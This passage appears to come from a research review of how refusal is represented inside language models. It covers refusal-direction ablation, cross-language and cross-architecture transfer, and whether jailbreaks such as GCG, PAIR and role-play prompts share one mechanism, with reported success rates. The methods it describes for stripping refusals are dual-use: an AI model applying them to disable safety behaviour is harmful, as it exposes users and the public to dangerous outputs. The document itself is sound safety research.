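λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0 and not both 0

fill a quarter of a plane, and the same construction in more dimensions gives a cone. The weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would push against refusal. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 series, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal. The quality was uneven. They tested 256 directions from each cone, and as the number of dimensions grew, more of them worked badly, especially in small models. Larger models may have more room for such directions: the 14B version of Qwen 2.5 uses 5,120 numbers per activation and the 1.5B version 1,536.

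A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they could all act on a single mechanism. Even two directions at right angles can depend on each other. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but the next layer computes its output from the altered activation and may then produce less of the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found a working direction at right angles to the mean-difference direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

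They therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions per model that passed and controlled refusal much better than random directions did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these directions together led to more harmful answers than removing the mean-difference direction. Removing several mean-difference directions taken from different layers did not produce this increase. This is good evidence that refusal in that model depends on more than one direction.

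The discovery of these independent directions is weaker evidence about how the model normally refuses. A search for directions with a given effect may find some that the model seldom uses on ordinary requests, and the researchers generated the example answers and refusals for this search by intervening on the original mean-difference direction. They also showed that text added to a prompt can suppress at least one of the independent directions, so an attacker can do this without editing the activations directly.

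Some other evidence against a single direction rests on confusing a vector's coordinates with separate directions. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that the coordinates of its steering vector for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined gradually in size instead of dropping off after the first few, and concluded from this that refusal does not lie in a single direction. But a vector with many large coordinates still points in one direction, as (0.6, 0.8) does.

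Reasoning models are a more serious complication, because part of their refusal is in the chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered such models on 100 harmful requests that they had refused. Steering worked less well when the model kept its original chain of thought than when it wrote a new one under steering. A compliant chain of thought written under steering still affected the answer when it was reused with steering switched off. In these models, removing a direction does not remove the reasons for refusing that are already written in the chain of thought.

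### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, for example when a question lacks necessary information or assumes that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concerned things the model cannot do, two concerned unclear or unanswerable questions, and one was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

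In Gemma, directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind typically had cosines of 0.95 or more. The safety and policy directions were closer to one another than to those for unclear questions or missing abilities.

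Cosines of this size have a definite consequence for ablation. Let u be a direction of length 1 whose cosine with the ablated direction r is c. Ablation turns u into u − cr, and

|u − cr|² = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

If the directions for two kinds of refusal have a cosine of 0.5, removing one leaves the other with √0.75, or 87%, of its original length. The remainder is 92% at a cosine of 0.4, 80% at 0.6 and only 31% at 0.95. At cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, removing the direction for one kind of refusal should therefore leave most of the signal for the other in place.

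The models' behaviour partly supports this. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories that involve unclear questions or missing abilities.

The differences nearly vanished under steering. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Steering that makes a model refuse almost everything can't reveal much about differences between directions. But the pattern was similar at lower strengths, although some of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. The other models showed exceptions. For example, the direction for incomplete questions left Qwen's refusal rate at 50%, the starting rate the researchers had set by their choice of test prompts.

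The reason given for refusing did change. Along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal from Gemma cited its nature or limits as an AI. Along the direction for incomplete questions, 76% of its refusals cited an unclear request. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mostly affect how a model refuses rather than whether it does.

To see what the directions have in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a few active features. Some features were active in all 11 kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched a particular style or subject. They could rebuild the original directions well from these features, with cosine similarities typically between 0.85 and 0.97. On this account, the 11 directions are different combinations of features, some of which they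 share.

One further result supports the idea of a common core but is difficult to interpret. The researchers tested how many previously refused requests, of all 11 kinds, each model stopped refusing when they removed a direction. Removing the general safety direction ended 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds ended 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Some advantage for the mixture is unsurprising given the geometry. If 11 directions of equal length all have cosines of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each one. But removing that average would still leave two thirds of each direction's length, so the geometry alone can't account for so many lost refusals. The low figures for the safety direction also fit poorly with the collapse of safety refusals in the same paper, and with what Arditi and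 colleagues found in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Details such as the choice of layer and example prompts evidently matter a great deal.

Researchers can thus use a single direction to remove most refusals in these three models, if they compute it from a broad enough set of examples. This makes the direction a shared weak point, even though the models arrive at refusals in several partly separate ways.

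### The same direction in other languages

Developers do much of their safety training in English, so other languages are a good test of how general the signal is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. When they ablated the English direction, models from four series answered many more harmful requests in every language. In three models, they instead ablated a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai, and compliance with harmful requests approached or exceeded 90% in nearly all the languages. Directions from different languages were close to parallel at the layer where the researchers measured them.

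Translating a harmful request can defeat a refusal even if the refusal signal is the same in every language. Before any ablation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how far harmful requests move along the shared direction. They measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama, the score was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. The explanation fits the general pattern but not every language, since Yoruba had by far the most failures despite scoring 0.32, higher than German and Chinese.

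This resembles the gap in coverage that Wei and colleagues described, but here we can see where the gap is. The model's refusal mechanism works in all of these languages, but requests in some of them fail to trigger it.

Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few resources for language technology. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

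| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are deceptive, because the model answered most of those requests anyway. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating how much of the remaining room for compliance an ablation uses up:

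Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The English direction has a Δ of about 0.8 on Bashkir requests and 0.9 on Tajik ones, so it controls what little refusal there is. The Tajik direction has a Δ of 0 on Tajik requests, and the Bashkir direction increases refusals in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from these two languages do not reliably control refusal in any language. However, the Tajik direction does have an effect on Belarusian requests, where its Δ is about 0.63.

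Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to about 1%, but compliance fell only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. At the layer where Ivanova measured the directions, the Bashkir one was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were more similar at later layers. The refusal signal may therefore exist in Bashkir at a different depth. These results come from one model and machine translations, which Ivanova could check only through related languages.

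A refusal direction can transfer better to another language than to another spelling of the same language. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits, and Leetspeak, which replaces letters in English words with similar-looking characters. In three Gemma models, removing the Arabic direction also removed refusals of the Arabizi requests the models could read. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the Arabic direction ended 51% of refusals of plain English requests. Removing the English direction ended at most 2% of refusals of Leetspeak, which that model reads well, so something other than the usual direction must support those refusals.

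### Carrying refusal from one model to another

Every model that Arditi and colleagues tested has a refusal direction, but the direction differs between models because each model has its own coordinates. A refusal vector copied straight from one model into another therefore won't generally match the second model's refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) report in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that earlier researchers who tried this found that the directions did not transfer.

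One can, however, try to align the internal representations of different models. Bosco and Srinivasan credit Oozeer and colleagues (2025) with showing that a learned map can carry a steering direction between models of the same architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan took on a harder case and carried refusal directions from transformers, the architecture of most language models, to models of other designs, including Falcon-Mamba. Transformers use attention to move information between tokens, while Falcon-Mamba keeps a running state that it updates with each token.

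They gave both models the same harmful and harmless prompts and found the rotation that brought the first model's activations closest to the second's on matching prompts. They applied that rotation to the first model's refusal direction and ablated the rotated direction in the second model. For comparison, they did the same with a random direction. The table shows how often each receiving model gave an unsafe answer.

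| Receiving model | Source of direction | No ablation | Carried-over direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, running-state part | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

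In Falcon-Mamba, removing the borrowed direction worked about as well as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5%. The results for RWKV-6 are less clear, because removing a random direction also did considerable damage, and those for the attention part of Zamba2 are too small to be decisive. A more flexible learned map also transferred refusal from transformers to two Mamba models and vice versa.

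Bosco and Srinivasan prefer the rotation because a flexible map might construct the second model's refusal direction out of unrelated material. They argue that a rotation cannot do this because it preserves all lengths and angles, but this overstates the case. In any space of two or more dimensions, some rotation will turn any given direction into any other, and a rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of adjustable quantities. Because the researchers fitted the rotation to harmful and harmless prompts, it should roughly match the difference between those groups.

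Their control tests are more persuasive. They trained a probe to detect harmful prompts in one model, used the rotation to transfer it to the other, and tested it on a category of harm that neither the probe nor the rotation had used. On the hardest category, the receiving model's own probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the transferred probe. The two probes' scores also varied together across the other categories. When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the transferred probe did worse than chance. The models therefore seem to arrange different kinds of harm in similar ways, including kinds not used to fit the rotation.

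A shared arrangement is less useful to an attacker than a shared vector would be, because fitting the rotation requires activations from the second model, and anyone who has those can compute that model's refusal direction directly. Carrying a direction over from another model helps mainly when labelled examples are scarce. In one comparison, both methods used the same small set of Falcon-Mamba examples, with false alarms limited to 5%. The direction carried over from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category, compared with 62.8% for the direction computed from those examples alone.

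Even the best place to measure the direction depends on the model's design. Bosco and Srinivasan got usable steering from directions computed on what a layer adds to the activation, but steering with directions computed on the running total mostly produced broken text. These models share a kind of structure, but researchers still have to locate it separately in each one.

### Why the signal is so narrow

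It isn't obvious why models built by different companies would concentrate refusal in so few dimensions. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes this to the refusal examples in training data, which tend to begin with the same words.

A model chooses its next token by comparing the final activation with a stored vector w(v) for each token v. Suppose a training example calls for a refusal that begins with token t. To make t more likely, the training signal pushes the final activation in the direction

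w(t) − Σ p(v) w(v)

where p(v) is the probability the model currently gives to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. If every refusal in the data begins with "I", then w(t) is the same in every example. Requests about weapons, fraud and harassment all push the activation partly in one direction, whatever their subject.

To measure how concentrated the result is, Labunets takes the shift dᵢ that separates each harmful prompt's activation from the average for harmless ones and computes the stable rank:

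stable rank = Σ |dᵢ|² / (largest possible value of Σ (dᵢ · u)²)

Here u can be any direction of length 1. The numerator is the total squared length of the shifts, and the denominator is the most of it that any one direction can capture. The stable rank is 1 if all the shifts lie along one line and 4 if they spread evenly over four directions at right angles. The same measure applied to the opening tokens equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals start the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common.

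In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the stable rank of the shifts was only about 1 to 3 across sets of 60 harmful prompts. Labunets also calculated how a training step on each refusal would change the activations. The main axis of those changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, which is far above chance but leaves much of the direction unexplained.

OLMo's developers released copies of the model from several stages of its training, so Labunets could check when the direction appears. The base model rarely refused, and ablation had almost no effect on it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction, which later stages barely rotated. But Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work on them. In some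 models, then, the common source could lie partly in pretraining.

In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned the chat version of OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and compared the resulting models once each refused about 60% of the time. With more first words, the shifts had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. Every model was trained on the same questions, so their subject can't explain the difference.

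Qi and colleagues showed that refusals are shallow, in that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Labunets's experiments suggest that training on a few stock openings also confines the change inside the model to a few directions. If so, developers who teach their models to begin refusals with "I'm sorry" or "I can't" would independently produce the same weakness, though the directions would have different coordinates in each model.

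The evidence so far comes from a single model with a billion parameters, and the decisive experiment trained it to refuse chemistry questions instead of dangerous requests. Labunets thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence. The experiments also removed only one direction at a time, and an attacker could try removing several from a model trained this way.

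## Do different jailbreaks change the model in the same way?

Researchers can stop a model from refusing by editing its activations, but someone using a chatbot can only change the prompt. Many kinds of prompt also stop the model from refusing. A string of nonsense tokens and a story about an evil adviser have little in common as text, but both may weaken the same signal inside the model.

Two groups tested this on open models and came to opposite conclusions. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) concluded that attacks share one mechanism, the suppression of the refusal direction. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) concluded that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt's activations, and that these features also vary between models.

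### Four attacks and one direction

Yu and colleagues tested four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes compliance likely when added to the request. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target answers. AutoDAN evolves prompts by repeatedly altering them and keeping the best. The fourth attack uses a fixed set of human-written templates.

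For each attack and model, the researchers kept only the requests on which the attack succeeded, according to HarmBench's classifier. They then calculated how the attack had shifted the activation of the last token of the user's turn:

s = (mean activation with the attack) − (mean activation for the same requests without it)

They computed a refusal direction r from harmful and harmless instructions, much as Arditi and colleagues had, and compared s with −r, the same direction reversed. In all but the earliest layers, the shift from every attack pointed partly along −r. The paper plots the cosine similarities without listing them and describes them as significantly above chance. The overlap could still be small, since a cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance but account for only 1% of the shift's squared length.

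The second test was an intervention. With r scaled to length 1, the researchers replaced each activation x of a successful attack with

x′ = x − (x · r) r + m r

where m is the average component along r for the original harmful requests. The attack could still change everything else about the activation, but the refusal component stayed where it would have been without the attack. The success rates of all four attacks fell steeply in all three models. Yu and colleagues conclude that suppressing this component is a general mechanism by which various kinds of attack jailbreak models.

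### What the two tests can show

The first test would give much the same result for almost any successful attack, because in every case the model is about to comply. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal component is above 3, and a harmful request starts at 5. An attack adds −3, 0 or +3 to the component with equal probability. On average, the attack doesn't change the component. But it succeeds only when the component falls by 3, so a researcher who looks only at successes will find a large, consistent shift away from refusal.

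Another problem is that Yu and colleagues did not require the model to have refused the original request. When a model would have answered anyway, the shift can't show how an attack overcomes a refusal. In their evaluation on a partly different set of 400 requests, Mistral gave harmful answers to 41.1% with no attack, Gemma to 28.7% and Llama to 10.4%. AutoDAN succeeded on Llama only 2.07% of the time in that evaluation, so the average shift for that combination may come from very few prompts.

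The intervention is better evidence. If the attacks had not changed the refusal component, restoring it would have had no effect. The attacks therefore seem to work only when this component is low. The intervention doesn't show how they lower it, though. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so raising the component may stop an attack no matter how the attack works.

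Burglars can similarly get past an alarm in different ways. One cuts the wire from the sensor, another moves too slowly for the sensor to detect, and a third has stolen the code. The siren stays silent each time, and setting it off by hand would probably scare away all three, even though they exploited different weaknesses.

Yu and colleagues have some evidence that restoring the component doesn't simply make a model refuse everything. With the component fixed, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, and Gemma's rose from 6.60 to 6.74. Models that refused every request would have done much worse. However, the table of these scores labels the altered models with the paper's name for ablation, which leaves some doubt about which change they underwent.

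The same paper also contains a hint that some jailbreaks work in other ways. After Yu and colleagues trained Llama to refuse even with the refusal direction removed, some GCG strings still worked, often by leading the model to reply in another language or in slang. Those strings may have bypassed the refusal direction altogether, or the researchers may have measured the direction too narrowly, since they computed it from instructions written in ordinary English.

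### A vector from one jailbreak that stops another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common mechanism without starting from the refusal direction. They began with 25 types of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues, and 352 harmful requests. They studied two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B, and dropped the jailbreak types that worked poorly, which left 12 to 14 for each model.

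For each type of jailbreak, they measured activations at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer, then subtracted the average for plain requests from the average for the same requests with the jailbreak. The resulting jailbreak vectors all had positive cosine similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

One way to interpret these numbers is to suppose that each vector is the sum of a part common to all jailbreaks and a part of its own. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) share the first component, and each has one that the other lacks. Their cosine is 0.5, and the shared part makes up half of each vector's squared length. If jailbreak vectors have this structure, roughly half of a typical jailbreak's effect on the activation is common to the others.

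Ball and colleagues then tested whether the vectors had similar effects. They took 20 successful prompts of each type, subtracted one type's vector from the activations at every token, and counted how many prompts still worked. The table shows the average over all types for five of the vectors. Before the subtraction, every figure was 100% by design.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
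|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd style rules, such as no long words | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Evil adviser role | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| GCG strings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

The GCG result is the most striking because its vector comes from strings with no readable meaning, yet it stopped jailbreaks based on role play and fiction. Vectors from either of Wei and colleagues' two categories, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, also worked against jailbreaks from the other. The random vector stopped about a third of the jailbreaks, partly by breaking the model's output, while jailbreak vectors mostly made the model refuse directly.

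Conversely, adding the vectors to plain harmful requests made the models comply 27% to 93% of the time, depending on the vector and the model. Adding a random vector made them comply 0% to 19% of the time.

These results show that very different jailbreaks have something in common that affects refusal. But the test has the same ambiguity as Yu and colleagues' restoration of the refusal component. If every jailbreak vector points partly away from refusal, subtracting any of them moves the model back towards refusal, however the jailbreak worked.

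Another result in the paper weakens the case for a single mechanism. Ball and colleagues computed what they call a harmfulness vector from activations at the end of harmful and harmless questions, which makes it very similar to Yu and colleagues' refusal direction. Most successful jailbreaks reduced the activation's similarity to this vector, but the size of the reduction did not correspond to how well a jailbreak worked. A jailbreak that hid the request among poetry assignments caused one of the largest reductions, but it worked on only 32.7% of requests in Vicuna 13B. The evil adviser jailbreak caused a smaller reduction in Qwen and worked on 96.9% of requests. In MPT, the reductions were small for all jailbreaks.

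If jailbreaks worked only by moving activations along this direction, techniques that moved them further should succeed more often. But jailbreaks might all need to cross some threshold, beyond which further movement makes no difference. Ball and colleagues think that reducing harmfulness may be only one way to succeed.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch and colleagues asked what separates a jailbreak that works from one that doesn't. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. They then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the activation of the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything.

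They tried three kinds of probe: a small transformer, a small network with eight hidden units, and a linear probe, which could detect only movement along a single direction. In the main experiments, they averaged each prompt's activations over all layers and used equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

When tested on new prompts from attacks they had seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for both Llama models and Ministral, and at least about 70% accurate for Qwen and Gemma. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70% and often no better than guessing. The non-linear probes had the same problem, so a non-linear pattern can't be the only cause.

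Ministral was the exception, with consistently better results on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without safety fine-tuning. An attack's success on such a model may depend less on overcoming refusal than on factors that are similar across attacks, such as whether the model understands the request.

But Ministral also supplied the most examples of success:

| Model | Median success rate of the 35 attacks | Success rate of the best attack |
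|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% |
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% |

On Llama 3.2, the best attack succeeded on about 42 of 300 requests and the median attack on about 6. A measured accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 42 successes and 42 failures, and about 11 points with 10 of each. The probes also had few successes to train on. But the small number of successes can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen had many more successes than either Llama model and its probes did worse even on attacks they had been trained on.

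A more serious problem is that a probe can predict whether attacks succeed without learning why they work. If a training set has equal numbers of prompts from two attacks, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time, a probe can be right 90% of the time just by recognising which attack was used and predicting success for the first and failure for the second. That probe will be useless on a third attack, even if all three work in the same way.

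A probe can easily learn this shortcut. When Ball and colleagues plotted the shifts that jailbreaks cause, the prompts clustered by type, and even the GCG prompts, which each have a different string, clustered together. Balancing successes and failures within each attack would fix this, because recognising the technique would no longer help the probe predict success. It would also help to report whether a probe ranks successful prompts of the new attack above failed ones, because a probe can rank them perfectly and still have an accuracy of 50% if its threshold is wrong for that attack.

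Kirch and colleagues' own steering experiment suggests that the probes learned something more general. When they adjusted activations until the eight-unit probe predicted success, attack success nearly doubled. Adjusting activations the other way reduced it. The 100 harmful requests they used contained no jailbreak, so at least part of what the probe had learned was not tied to a technique. They also acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

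Even without these problems, the result wouldn't contradict that of Yu and colleagues, who compared attacked prompts with the original requests. Kirch and colleagues compared attacked prompts that worked with ones that failed. Suppose every attack weakens refusal by a similar amount, and success depends on whether the model can still make sense of the altered request. The shifts would then look alike across attacks, but a probe for success would still have to learn something different for each one.

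### Small studies of internal traces

Two studies examine in more detail how jailbreaks affect the model's internal processing. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, mapped which internal features of Llama 2 7B influence which others. They made a separate map for each prompt in 30 pairs, each consisting of a harmless prompt and an attack. Only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded.

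Jailbreak success was correlated with how much the attack changed the strongest chains of influence in the harmless prompt's map (r = 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). It was not correlated with a measure that Wagle and colleagues call safety suppression. They infer that successful jailbreaks go around safety mechanisms instead of switching them off, which would contradict Yu and colleagues.

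The evidence is too thin for that, partly because only four attacks succeeded. The measure of safety suppression counts features that were active on the harmless prompt and weaker on the attack. A prompt about cooking gives a model little reason to activate safety features, so the measure is weak evidence that the attack suppressed any. When the researchers switched off the three features that had emerged most strongly in each successful attack, the model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. In another 500 pairs, 42 attacks succeeded, but the harmless prompt and the attack in each pair were on unrelated topics. The two maps had no chains in common, and the measure that had predicted success was always zero.

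In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) covered more models, comparing jailbreak prompts with harmless prompts in eight. They found that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt, starting in early layers. Three of the eight were base models, which have little refusal to overcome, so overcoming refusal can't explain the difference. It probably reflects the content and style of jailbreak prompts. The researchers caution that being able to separate the prompts at a layer is not evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak.

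They did try an intervention, on a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to stop refusing. They skipped the layers where the classifier most strongly detected a jailbreak, which blocked 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless ones. However, they counted incoherent output as a block and did not test GCG or PAIR. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked relied on a persona or role play. Such jailbreaks may work differently from the rest, but there are too few cases to be sure.

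### A common last step or a common origin

All of this evidence fits two explanations. Jailbreaks may all interfere with the same early part of the model's processing, with everything that follows being a consequence. Alternatively, they may interfere with different parts of the processing and share only the last step before the reply, a weak refusal signal.

There is already some evidence of different routes to the last step. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that, in the work of Zhao and colleagues, some jailbreaks weakened refusal without reversing the model's judgement that the request was harmful. *HARC* measured harmfulness and refusal separately and found three patterns while the model was reading the prompt:

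| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play prompt | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Reversed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The row for PAIR helps explain how Yu and colleagues could find one mechanism where others find several. Their direction, like Arditi and colleagues', mixes the harmfulness and refusal signals, so an attack that lowers either one would appear as movement away from the same direction. The choice of layer can also hide the difference. *HARC* found that the separate directions had merged into a single axis in some layers, so a researcher who measured only those layers would find that DAN and PAIR did the same thing.

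The two signals were strong again once the model had begun a harmful answer to DAN or PAIR, but too late to change the answer. This fits the finding of Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. It also means that different jailbreaks are most likely to look alike just before the reply, which is when Yu and colleagues, Ball and colleagues, and Kirch and colleagues all took their measurements.

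These measured signals can change without affecting the outcome, though. To find the cause, researchers have to change the model's processing at a particular point and see whether the outcome changes. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used it on 300 pairs of jailbreak attempts. Both attempts in a pair made the same request, but one had a GCG string that worked and the other had a string that failed. The researchers took the attention heads' outputs at the tokens just before the reply in the successful attempt and copied them into the failed one. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded.

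This experiment locates a point through which GCG's effect passes, but that point is again at the end of the prompt, and the experiment covers only one type of attack. Testing for a common origin would require patching earlier points and copying activations between different attacks. A researcher could start with requests that the model reliably refuses, apply several attacks to each, and keep both the successful and failed attempts. For each attack, the researcher would copy activations from successful attempts into failed ones, a few tokens and one layer at a time, to find the earliest point at which this changes the outcome. Copying the change found there into a failed attempt of another type would then test whether the two attacks share an origin.

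| Where the change is copied | If attacks share an origin | If they share only a last step |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the request, early layers | A change from one attack makes others succeed | It works only within the same type of attack |
| Tokens just before the reply, late layers | It works across attacks | It works across attacks |

Both accounts predict the same result in the bottom row, which is why experiments at the end of the prompt can't decide between them.

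Comparing jailbreaks is difficult in practice because a GCG prompt and a role-play story differ in length and wording, so it isn't obvious which tokens correspond. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) partly solves this by matching the tokens of a jailbreak to those of the original request. It then patches the jailbreak's activations towards the original's to find the smallest change that brings the refusal back. The method explains one jailbreak at a time, but applying it to many could show whether the smallest effective changes occur at the same points and involve the same concepts.

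A failed transfer between attacks would also need a control, because copying activations between very different texts may disrupt the model's processing. Researchers could first copy activations between two role-play stories with different plots. If that works but copying from a role-play story to a GCG prompt fails, the failure is more likely due to a difference in how the attacks work.

Xu and colleagues provide the basis for an easier preliminary test. They measure an attack's "depth of disruption" as the distance between the average activations of its successful and failed prompts. Because both groups use the same attack, subtracting one average from the other largely removes the effect of the attack's style. The distance has no direction, but the subtraction also gives a vector, which could be compared across attacks at each layer. If the vectors were nearly parallel from the layer where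 they first appear, that would favour a common origin. If they started out unrelated and became parallel only in late layers, the attacks would probably share only the last step.

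## When a jailbreak found on one model works on another

Since 2023, researchers have taken jailbreaks found on one model and tried them, unchanged, on others. Their early results seemed to contradict each other.

### Strings that carried over to commercial models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced GCG, also made the best-known claim of transfer. The researchers used two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to search for the strings. They found two strings using Vicuna alone and a third using both models together, then joined all three to make a fourth. They added the strings to 388 harmful requests, sent these to commercial models, and counted any reasonable attempt to carry out a request as a success.

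| Commercial model | Request alone | Best short string | Any of the four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The rows are not quite comparable, because PaLM 2 had eight chances to fail on each prompt and the researchers thought an input filter might have protected Claude. Still, strings found on publicly downloadable models worked on several models from other companies, though they hardly worked on Claude 2.

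The researchers suggested that the difference came from Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between independent models. The researchers proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks found on the copies would work better on the originals.

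They also found that a longer search could make transfer worse. Over the first half of the search, the strings got better at attacking both the source models and the commercial ones. After that, progress on the source models levelled off and success on the commercial models began to fall. The search had apparently started to exploit details that only the source models had.

Other researchers soon questioned how general the result was. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy found little transfer to models trained with preference optimisation. Angell and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that transfer is unreliable. Preference training can't be the only obstacle, because OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human preferences, and the attacks transferred more easily to them. That might be because Vicuna was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations.

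### Images that worked on one model only

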